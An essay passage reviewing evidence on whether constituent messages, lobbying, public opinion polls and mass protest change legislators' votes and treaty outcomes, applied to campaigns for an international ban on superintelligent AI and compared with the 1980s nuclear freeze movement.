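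Earlier laboratory studies had been more encouraging. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, describes two in which congressional staff drew up mock schedules and favoured constituents over representatives of political action committees, which raise and distribute campaign money. Staff may favour constituents less when they make real schedules. The response to a request may also depend on who sends it, even when the request is well written and the wording is the same. In another experiment Magee reports, 4,859 emails asked state legislators for help in registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5 per cent of those signed "Jake Mueller" and 55.3 per cent of those signed "DeShawn Jackson", a name that Americans more often associate with Black men.

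### Whether constituents' messages change votes

Legislators who receive many letters in favour of a bill often vote for it, but people may write more to legislators they think will agree. To test whether letters change votes, researchers choose at random which legislators receive messages and then compare how the two groups vote.

Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, published such an experiment in 2009. A coalition in New Hampshire was campaigning for a bill on smoke-free workplaces. Bergan randomly divided 120 members of the state's 424-seat legislature into two groups, and supporters sent about three emails to each legislator in only one of the groups. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points, but the true effect could have been very large or close to nothing. If each group had 60 members and about half would have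 voted yes anyway, a simple comparison has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way.

Bergan and Richard Cole ran a larger test in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They randomly assigned each of the 148 state legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none. Bergan and Cole detected no further gain from additional calls, but with about 37 legislators in each group, they could easily have missed a modest one.

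Bergan suggested that state legislators hear from so few people about most bills that a handful of calls stands out. Michigan's parties had not taken clear positions on bullying, and the press gave it little coverage. Bergan expected smaller effects on publicised and polarising issues, and warned that few experiments of this kind had been done.

Sending more messages may even make legislators less responsive. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* surveyed state legislators about what happens when sending one more email costs almost nothing. The number of messages had no effect on their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. These are survey answers, not votes, but they fit the idea that legislators discount messages that look mass-produced. Software that can write hundreds of different letters in a minute will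 make it harder for legislators to tell which letters took a constituent some effort.

Constituents can also tell a legislator what other people in the district think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the survey results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with district opinion. Coppock's reanalysis, *Information Spillovers* (2016), at first suggested that the full effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators had passed the information on. Coppock then found a coding error and withdrew that conclusion, but the correction did not overturn Butler and Nickerson's result.

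Getting legislators to look at such information can be difficult. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to consult an online summary of their constituents' views. Only 11 per cent opened it in one experiment and 2.3 per cent in the other, and those who did were no better at estimating local opinion afterwards. The New Mexico figures, by contrast, concerned a decision only weeks away. A constituent with local survey results would do well to raise them shortly before a relevant vote.

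### What lobbyists' expertise adds

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether expert briefings can move legislators' votes, as messages from untrained constituents may. In each of four experiments in two American state legislatures, one of three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators technical information about pending measures.

The lobbyist in the first experiment was a disabled veteran who campaigned out of conviction and knew the legislature well. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and briefed each on four bills about veterans. The estimated effect on co-sponsorship was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval, about −5 to +3, excludes a gain as large as the one in Michigan.

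In the other three experiments, professionals sent legislators research on higher education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The estimated effects were −1.4, −0.9 and 0.0 points. These tests are weaker because hardly any legislators tweeted under any condition, and in two of the experiments the comparison group also received an email asking for a tweet, so those two measured only the effect of adding research. All four experiments took place after the bills were largely written. Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when legislators are deciding what to propose.

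In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings to other legislators. Camp and colleagues describe the staffer as influential, but their adjusted estimate, 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.1, is compatible with no effect. They also cite a telephone experiment by Alan Yan in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

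A plausible explanation for the difference is that a constituent shows a legislator that someone in the district cares about the vote. A lobbyist's research note contains nothing about the district, and the legislator knows who paid for it. But nobody has yet tested both kinds of contact on a bill about an international agreement.

### From a 12-point effect to a won vote

Suppose 20 legislators are undecided and messages make each 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes. The expected gain is 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 votes. Whether this changes the result depends on how many of the 20 votes the bill needs. The table assumes that each legislator would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, and that they decide independently.

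| Yes votes needed from the 20 | Chance of passing without messages | Chance with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87% | 99% |
| 12 | 25% | 67% |
| 16 | Under 1% | 7% |

Volunteers with limited time should therefore look for close votes and check whether the parties are letting their members choose freely. Legislators who follow a party line do not decide independently, so messaging them individually may achieve nothing.

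Treaties often fall too far short of the votes they need for citizens' messages to change the outcome. In 1999, the US Senate voted 48 to 51 on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed 67 votes in favour. If messages had converted 12 per cent of the opponents, the treaty would have gained about six votes and still fallen 13 short.

A result on a state bill may also not carry over to a treaty for other reasons. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents roughly 3,500 people, so three emails are noticeable. In 2013 a typical congressional office received more than 1,000 messages a week. Treaties also tend to attract organised opposition, and senators may see a vote on one as a vote on the president who signed it. Even if the Senate approves a treaty, other countries still decide for themselves whether to join.

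Research on an actual international agreement is discouraging. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld tracked the positions of members of Congress before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement. They found no evidence that members changed their positions as opinion in their constituencies shifted, and thought interest groups might explain those positions better. Like trade deals, limits on AI create winners and losers who can afford lobbyists.

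Legislators' own beliefs also strongly affect how they vote. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, compared 4,192 votes by legislators in ten American states with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time, and their ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. Electing a different legislator may therefore change more than writing to the current one, but elections come only every few years.

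### ControlAI's campaign in Britain and Canada

Campaign groups in Britain can get supporters to write to their MPs. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, emailed a randomly chosen four-fifths of 119,362 supporters whose MPs had not backed one. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues found that 3.4 per cent of those emailed used the campaign's website to write to their MP, compared with 0.1 per cent of the rest. The emails produced 3,344 additional messages to 346 MPs, or about ten each. The experiment did not measure whether any MP changed position, and Britain left the European Union without a second referendum.

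ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its staff brief lawmakers, and volunteers use its website to write to their own representatives. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, lists more than 125 supporters among British lawmakers and more than 30 in Canada, fewer than one in ten members of either parliament. The group also reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States since November 2024.

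ControlAI attributes its support among British lawmakers partly to thousands of messages from the public. The messages may have helped, but the same lawmakers could also have heard from ControlAI's staff, read the news and talked to colleagues. No independent researcher appears to have compared them with similar lawmakers who received no messages. The null results of Camp and colleagues don't settle whether ControlAI's briefings worked, because the lobbyists in that study dealt with finished bills, while ControlAI often introduces a subject that lawmakers have never considered. ControlAI could better measure the effect of messages by choosing at random which lawmakers' constituents it asks to write first.

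ControlAI tells visitors to its website that AI poses a risk of human extinction, but a warning can persuade people without getting them to act. Magee describes an experiment in which a group emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Adding a paragraph about the threat to recipients' health or food made them more concerned, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13 to 15 per cent. Nobody knows whether the same applies to letters about AI, but a campaign with a large mailing list could easily test this.

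The British campaign reached the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September 2026. On the 8th, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of major economies. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

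| Stage | Result | Who did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to lawmakers | Thousands, by ControlAI's count | Volunteers |
| Briefings | More than 400 lawmakers in four countries | ControlAI's staff |
| Public support | More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers | Staff and volunteers, in unknown proportions |
| Bill and letter in Britain | One bill; more than 70 signatures | Sobel and the other lawmakers, with ControlAI publishing the letter |
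| Change in British government policy | None on a ban | |

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The rule is a good way to get attention, but most bills introduced this way never become law without the government's help. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. On the Fridays set aside for such bills, other bills usually come first, and if time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting.

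If enough MPs sign a call for a law, the government may introduce one. In the mid-2000s, Friends of the Earth asked its supporters to press their MPs for a climate law, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed a motion calling for one. The government then introduced its own bill, which became the Climate Change Act 2008. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite research crediting the campaign with a pivotal role. The 2026 letter has far less support. Its 70 signatories include peers and fall far short of a Commons majority, and Burnham could refuse them without much political damage.

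The request about the G20 may be more achievable. The G20's members include the United States and China, and the country holding the presidency shapes the agenda. Burnham could raise superintelligence there without accepting Sobel's bill. The G20 works by consensus and does not normally write treaties, so its leaders would be more likely to issue a statement than to agree to a ban.

Even less evidence connects signatures with policy in Canada. The government joined the September and November declarations on AI, but neither bans superintelligence, and Canada could have joined both without any pressure from ControlAI's supporters.

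### The American bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go further than Sobel's. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) likened to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

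Sanders presented the issue as one for that autumn's congressional elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and the president opposed far milder rules. Even so, voters could ask every candidate whether they would support it and quote the answers later. Neither this bill nor Sobel's had become law by early December 2026.

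If the American bill did pass, it would bind the United States whether or not China, the other pivotal state, did the same. Supporters could argue that this would make an American offer to China more credible. Opponents could reply that China would have less reason to make concessions once the United States had stopped. In Putnam's terms, a law that ruled out any weaker agreement would also narrow the American win-set.

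Critics have also attacked the bill's scope. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, people who wrote to Congress to stop a future technology could be supporting prison sentences for work on systems they use every day. Before asking a representative to co-sponsor the bill, a constituent could ask which existing systems it would cover and who would decide.

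## Finding out what the public wants and whether leaders follow

A constituent who wants a representative to back a bill or a treaty can point out that most voters agree, and polls on AI often show that they do. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, taken in late September 2026, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 54 per cent of Republicans. According to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), President Trump still opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Before relying on such a majority, a campaigner needs to know how solid it is and whether politicians have any reason to follow it.

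### How to read a poll about an agreement

The wording of the question matters most in interpreting a poll. Ipsos (2026), in a 21-country survey for Google, asked people to choose between advancing science through AI innovation and protecting affected industries through regulation. Innovation was chosen by 58 per cent and regulation by 41 per cent. The question set science, which most people like, against protecting industries, and left out safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Few people would want a technology released before it is safe, and the question put little emphasis on what they might lose by waiting. Both sponsors had a stake in the answer, though that does not make either result false.

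Pollsters also tend to find more support for a policy when they offer no alternative. In experiments in the United States and Israel, people supported military action much more when researchers asked about it alone than when they also offered diplomacy as a choice. A fair question about an AI treaty would mention what might happen instead, such as separate national laws.

The share of people who answer "don't know" gives an idea of how far opinion could still move. In YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026), 41 per cent of Americans viewed the International Criminal Court favourably, 24 per cent viewed it unfavourably and 35 per cent had no opinion. Only 16 per cent had no opinion of the UN. Leaving out the "don't know" option can also change the other answers. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16 per cent were not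 sure and 21 per cent thought the pace was about right or too slow. In AP-NORC's poll, which reported no "not sure" answers, 35 per cent chose "about right" or "too slow". The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was almost the same in both polls (63 and 64 per cent), so that majority probably does not depend on undecided people picking an answer at random.

Support often shrinks when a question mentions a trade-off. In a poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they favoured a deal with Iran even if Iran could keep its enriched uranium. The result was 34 per cent for, 26 per cent against and 29 per cent unsure. YouGov did not ask the remaining 11 per cent, who had already rejected making a deal to end the war as quickly as possible. Including them, 37 per cent were against, so quoting "34 to 26" presents a narrow deficit as a lead.

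It is harder to measure how much people care. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but respondents could call every goal on the list important. Ranking makes people choose between issues. When the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, GZERO Media (2026) reported. That placed AI ahead of immigration.

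Some researchers brief people before asking for their judgement. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a group at the University of Maryland, described harms from AI, such as fake videos and stolen data, before asking Americans about proposals for national and international rules. Citizens' assemblies also brief their participants, at much greater length. The results show what people might want if they knew more, but politicians have to answer to voters who were never briefed.

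### What surveys found in 2025 and 2026

Most people support international cooperation in principle. The polling firm Focaldata surveyed 36,405 people in 34 countries between 8 August and 10 September 2025 for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), and summarised the answers in *Landmark survey reveals strong but fragile global support for cooperation* (2025). Ipsos also asks more than 22,000 people in 31 countries about three statements on global solidarity each year for the organisation Global Nation. *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Hope and Damluji, 2026) lists the statements, and UNDP's *Most of the world wishes to cooperate* reports two of the results.

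*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people in 47 countries, and Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports one covering 25.

| Survey | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Focaldata | Their country should work with others on shared problems, even when this requires some compromise over its own interests | 55% agreed |
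| Focaldata | Cooperation, if it is proven to solve global problems | 75% in favour |
| Ipsos for Global Nation | International institutions should be able to enforce solutions on issues like the environment | Nearly two-thirds agreed |
| Ipsos for Global Nation | "I want my taxes to go towards global problems" | About 40% agreed |
| Gillespie and colleagues | AI regulation is required | 70% agreed |
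| Gillespie and colleagues | Existing laws on AI in their country are sufficient | 43% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | Trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |

Support in the Focaldata survey was 20 points higher when people could assume that cooperation worked than when they had to accept a compromise. Under a real treaty, countries usually have to compromise first and see results later, if at all. In the Ipsos survey, more people likewise supported giving powers to a distant institution than paying taxes. Hope and Damluji found that agreement with all three statements rose in nearly every country in 2026 after several years of decline, so campaigners should check the date of any figure they quote.

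Surveys differ on how many Americans trust their government to regulate AI. The share was 31 per cent according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the lowest of any country in that survey, but 44 per cent in Pew's. The wording may explain some of the gap, because the first survey asked about regulating AI "responsibly" and Pew asked about doing so "effectively", and a person could easily think the government capable but not responsible. Party loyalty also seems to affect the answers. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted their country on AI, compared with 36 per cent on the Democratic side. With a Republican in the White House, some respondents were probably judging the president, and the figures may swap after an election.

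Polls on whether America has enough regulation differ even more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65 per cent thought the government had done too little. Stanford HAI reports a survey in which only 41 per cent expected federal rules not to go far enough, while 27 per cent expected them to go too far. Annenberg asked about the past, which people can judge from the news, whereas respondents to the other survey had to make a prediction about rules that did not exist yet, and about a third were unsure.

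Comparisons between countries need even more care. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries, and Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. People in China may also hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster. That could have affected the parallel American and Chinese surveys in Li's *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (2026), where each public trusted its own government most on AI and the rival government least. The American result fits Pew's finding that 13 per cent of Americans trust China to regulate AI. Supporters of an agreement between the two countries would probably do better to emphasise inspections than goodwill.

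### How people weigh the parts of an agreement

Researchers learn little about which AI treaty people would accept by asking whether they support "an AI treaty". They can learn more with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. If a feature makes no difference to people's choices, proposals that include it will win about half the time.

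Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, ran one with 45,135 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024. They varied four features:

- how many of the world's 195 countries take part: 40, 80, 120 or 160
- who leads: the UN, the European Union, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together
- how members enforce it: globally, multilaterally, at home or not at all
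- what it covers: AI risks in general, or one of user data, job losses, discrimination, misinformation and autonomous weapons

Broad participation had the strongest effect on which proposals people chose. People in all six countries also preferred UN leadership and some form of enforcement. No single feature was decisive, since proposals with any given feature won roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the time in the national results. The experiment varied the number of members but not which countries they were, so it cannot show whether people would still prefer 160 members if the United States and China stayed out.

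When asked directly about their worries, people mentioned autonomous weapons and job losses most, but proposals to protect user data did best in the experiment. Gallego and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested that people may expect rules on data to work better. If so, a campaign that chooses its demand by asking what frightens people most could end up with one that people don't expect to work.

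A newer experiment made respondents choose between safety and innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either governments or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

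Respondents in the two countries that matter most did not prefer international rules either. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Gillespie and colleagues, by contrast, found clear majorities for international law on AI in every country they surveyed. Their respondents could endorse several kinds of regulation at once, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose. An American may support both national and international rules without having a strong preference between them. For a campaign, this means a US president who prefers national rules is not obviously defying the public, even if the public wants AI regulated.

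People with high incomes, university degrees and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else in the study. Politicians spend much of their time with such people and may underestimate how cautious other voters are.

### Whether leaders follow opinion

Comparing polls with policy cannot show whether leaders follow the public, because leaders also shape public opinion, and leaders and the public react to the same events. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) avoided this problem in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* by running experiments with members of the Israeli parliament. They described a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they believed that going against the public would be politically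 damaging.

Voters can also influence policy by choosing different leaders. Tomz and colleagues asked citizens in Israel and the United States to judge parties or candidates whose policies and personal traits varied at random. In both countries, security policy affected people's choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a treaty an election issue.

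The Israeli finding conflicts with the study of the North American Free Trade Agreement, in which members of Congress did not appear to follow shifts in local opinion. The subject may explain some of the difference, because a decision to go to war gets far more attention than most treaties. The Israeli legislators also saw the poll result. American legislators rarely opened a summary of local opinion when researchers offered one, so a leader who would respond to a poll may never see it. And because the crisis was imaginary, the Israeli legislators could follow the public without facing ministers, generals or party leaders who disagreed.

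### Why a majority may change nothing

A politician seeking re-election has more reason to count the people who will change their vote over an issue than to count supporters. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 voters favour a treaty and 200 oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 15 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the treaty, a legislator who backs it gains 13 votes and loses 30.

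Even voters who care about AI may not know whom to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent the Republicans, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Two-thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, yet he cannot run for president again, and people who disapprove may still prefer his party on prices or immigration.

Opponents with money at stake find it easier to organise than the public does. A rule that costs a few companies billions gives each of them a reason to hire lobbyists, but its benefits are spread so thinly that most citizens will not spend an afternoon supporting it. AI companies disagree about regulation, however. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, opposes strict rules, while Anthropic has backed Public First Action,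 a group that supports safeguards.

Majority support for a policy can also weaken when a government argues against it. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested this in a survey experiment with Americans, most of whom support eliminating nuclear weapons. They showed participants either official criticism of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons or signals that other groups opposed it. Both reduced support for the treaty, but official criticism had the larger effect, especially when it addressed security or the treaty's institutional flaws.

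The messages hardly changed what people thought of nuclear weapons. People can still want a world without nuclear weapons after being persuaded not to support a particular treaty, so a poll about eliminating the weapons is a poor guide to support for a specific way of doing it. Daarstad, Park and Balogh replicated and extended the experiment in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog and colleagues maintained that messages opposing the treaty can significantly reduce support for it.

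A survey experiment measures opinion minutes after people read a message, but in a real campaign supporters would respond. The effect could fade, or it could grow as officials repeat the criticism for years. A group that wants an AI treaty could run its own experiment by showing half of a sample the strongest argument against the treaty, such as the claim that China would cheat and take the lead. If support is much lower in that half, the group should work on its answer, or on the treaty's inspection rules, before it publishes the poll.

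### Opinion as a limit

Public opinion may rule out some policies even when it does not decide which policy a government chooses. The American political scientist V. O. Key compared it in 1961 to a system of dikes, which channel government action without fixing its exact course. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argued that fear of public revulsion helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons after 1945.

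Limits of this kind are hard to prove because the evidence is what leaders did not do, and they usually had other reasons for holding back, such as fear of retaliation in the nuclear case. The limits may also be weaker than they look. In a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that many Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if it were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy a terrorist target.

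Public opinion can keep governments from cooperating as well as from acting recklessly. Gallego and colleagues thought the public might play only a minor part in AI governance but could still hold governments back where distrust and nationalism are growing. A hostile public shrinks what Putnam called the win-set, the range of international agreements that could win approval at home. A favourable public leaves room for a deal, though the leader may not want it.

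In polls on AI, the clearest limit the public sets is human control, which large majorities of both American parties support. Few politicians would openly oppose it, which may be one reason Trump could reject global rules and still agree with Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions. But it constrains politicians little, since they can claim that almost any policy keeps humans in control. Pollsters could find out what voters would not accept by asking about a particular act, such as releasing a model that has failed an independent safety test.

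## Protests and mass petitions

Polls are bad at measuring how much people care. Protests and petitions give politicians a better idea, because participants have to give up some time. The biggest attempt to win an arms agreement this way was the American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze, but they had signed two major disarmament treaties by 1991. Scholars still disagree about how much the protesters contributed to those treaties.

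### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979, Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed to peace groups that they call for both the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the nuclear arms race. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several of these groups already wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with a halt if it applied to both countries. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

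Forsberg and a colleague drew up a four-year plan to win over peace organisations first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. Local supporters did not wait. In November 1980 they put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts, where 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it approved. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won the presidency the same day. Yet Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that 30 of the 33 communities in the area that voted for Reagan also voted for the freeze.

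Town votes gave volunteers a local goal they could win. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the nuclear freeze, and by the middle of that year the campaign was active in three-quarters of congressional districts. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Campaigners collected more than 2.3 million signatures and delivered them to both the American and the Soviet missions to the UN. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which passed in nine of the ten states and all but three of the cities and counties that voted on it. Across five polls in 1983, support averaged 72 per cent, with 20 per cent opposed.

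The White House took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from several agencies and told each of them to make at least four public appearances within 30 days, as Wittner reported in *Boston Review*. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it. *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) uses White House papers to show that aides also hoped to split Catholic supporters from the secular organisers by drawing attention to abortion.

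In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149. By then members had added so many qualifications that the text contradicted itself, according to Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*. The resolution was not binding and did nothing to slow the build-up. In October the Senate, where Republicans had a majority, voted 58 to 40 to set the proposal aside.

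The movement then shrank. Newspapers and television lost interest after 1983, and Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate who had endorsed the freeze, lost 49 states to Reagan in 1984. Maar blames politicians who adopted the popular slogan but weakened the policy. He also thinks Reagan took over the campaign's momentum in March 1983 by proposing a defence against nuclear missiles, which offered frightened voters a different kind of safety. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with another peace group.

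### How protest can reach policy

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf joined the freeze protests as a student and later studied whether they made any difference. His 1991 dissertation, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, identifies four ways protest can affect what a government does. The Reagan years offer an example of each.

- Electoral pressure: politicians worry about losing votes. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that the public's fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" in 1984.
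- A broken elite consensus: protest encourages legislators and experts to stop deferring to the president. Congress paid for only 50 of the new MX long-range missiles, and senators wanted a real commitment to arms control in return for the money.
- Ideas taken up inside the bureaucracy: officials borrow a proposal because it helps them in their own disputes. In 1981 the administration offered to cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, an offer known as the zero option. One official joked to a British campaigner that they had got the idea from the protesters' banners.
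- The public diplomacy of foreign governments: a rival makes offers that appeal to the protesters and puts the president on the defensive. In 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, announced a halt to new missile deployments in the European part of his country.

Protesters may be able to influence policy through elections only when a receptive party is in office. *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) compares party platforms with newspaper coverage of anti-nuclear protest. Its draft results suggest that Democrats respond to protest more than Republicans do. The Democrats adopted the nuclear freeze as a position in 1984, but they did not control the White House.

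Knopf also tested the effect of protest statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), which analysed when the United States was willing to enter talks on strategic (long-range nuclear) arms during the Cold War. He found that anti-nuclear protest was a significant source of those decisions. However, fear of war can both bring people onto the streets and persuade a president to negotiate, and governments made so few such decisions in four decades that it is hard to separate the two explanations. In at least one clear exception, President Lyndon Johnson began pursuing strategic arms talks in the 1960s when there was little protest.

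Knopf concluded in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that protesters can get arms control onto the agenda but have little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. Reagan had wanted to finish modernising American nuclear forces before negotiating, but the freeze campaign made him start sooner. Campaigners can become useful again at ratification if they support the treaty and the president needs votes in the Senate.

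*Useless Protest?* (Giugni, 2007) gives a less favourable estimate. It tracked the American peace, environmental and anti-nuclear-power movements between 1975 and 1995, and found that protest had little or no effect on policy by itself. Where protest did seem to matter, the protesters also had political allies or favourable public opinion, and usually needed both. Giugni expected the peace movement to have the hardest task, because national security is a core interest of the state and other countries limit what a government can concede. But he measured policy by government spending, so a president who opened arms talks while raising the defence budget, as Reagan did, would appear to have ignored the protesters.

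### Who deserves credit for the treaties

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to eliminate their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In 1991 they signed START I, which reduced their long-range arsenals. Wittner gives the anti-nuclear movement much of the credit for both treaties.

His best evidence concerns the zero option, which officials offered partly to calm protesters. Reagan wrote that it came out of "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where huge crowds were protesting against the planned American missiles. Some officials said they had designed it for the Soviet Union to reject. In February 1987, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also limit American missile defences. He told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner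 committee, that he was responding to world public opinion. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that backing out of the zero option at that point would have been "political dynamite".

Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). He argues that Reagan got the INF Treaty because he ignored the protesters. A freeze in 1982 would have left Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe with no American equivalent. Reagan began deploying the American missiles in late 1983, which gave him something to trade. In Ford's view, the MX missile helped produce START I in the same way, and Gorbachev's reforms eased the tension that had made agreement impossible. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) adds that START I was less a compromise than a victory for the American idea of a stable nuclear balance. That is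 consistent with Knopf's finding that protesters rarely shape the terms of agreements.

The timing somewhat weakens Wittner's argument, because the American movement was well past its peak when the treaties were signed. Peterson thinks it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign and had no influence on policy in his second term. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so he may not have needed much persuading. Concern about re-election cannot fully explain his pursuit of an agreement either, since he continued it after 1984, when he could not run again. By then Shultz was warning him that Congress would not pay for important weapons without serious negotiations.

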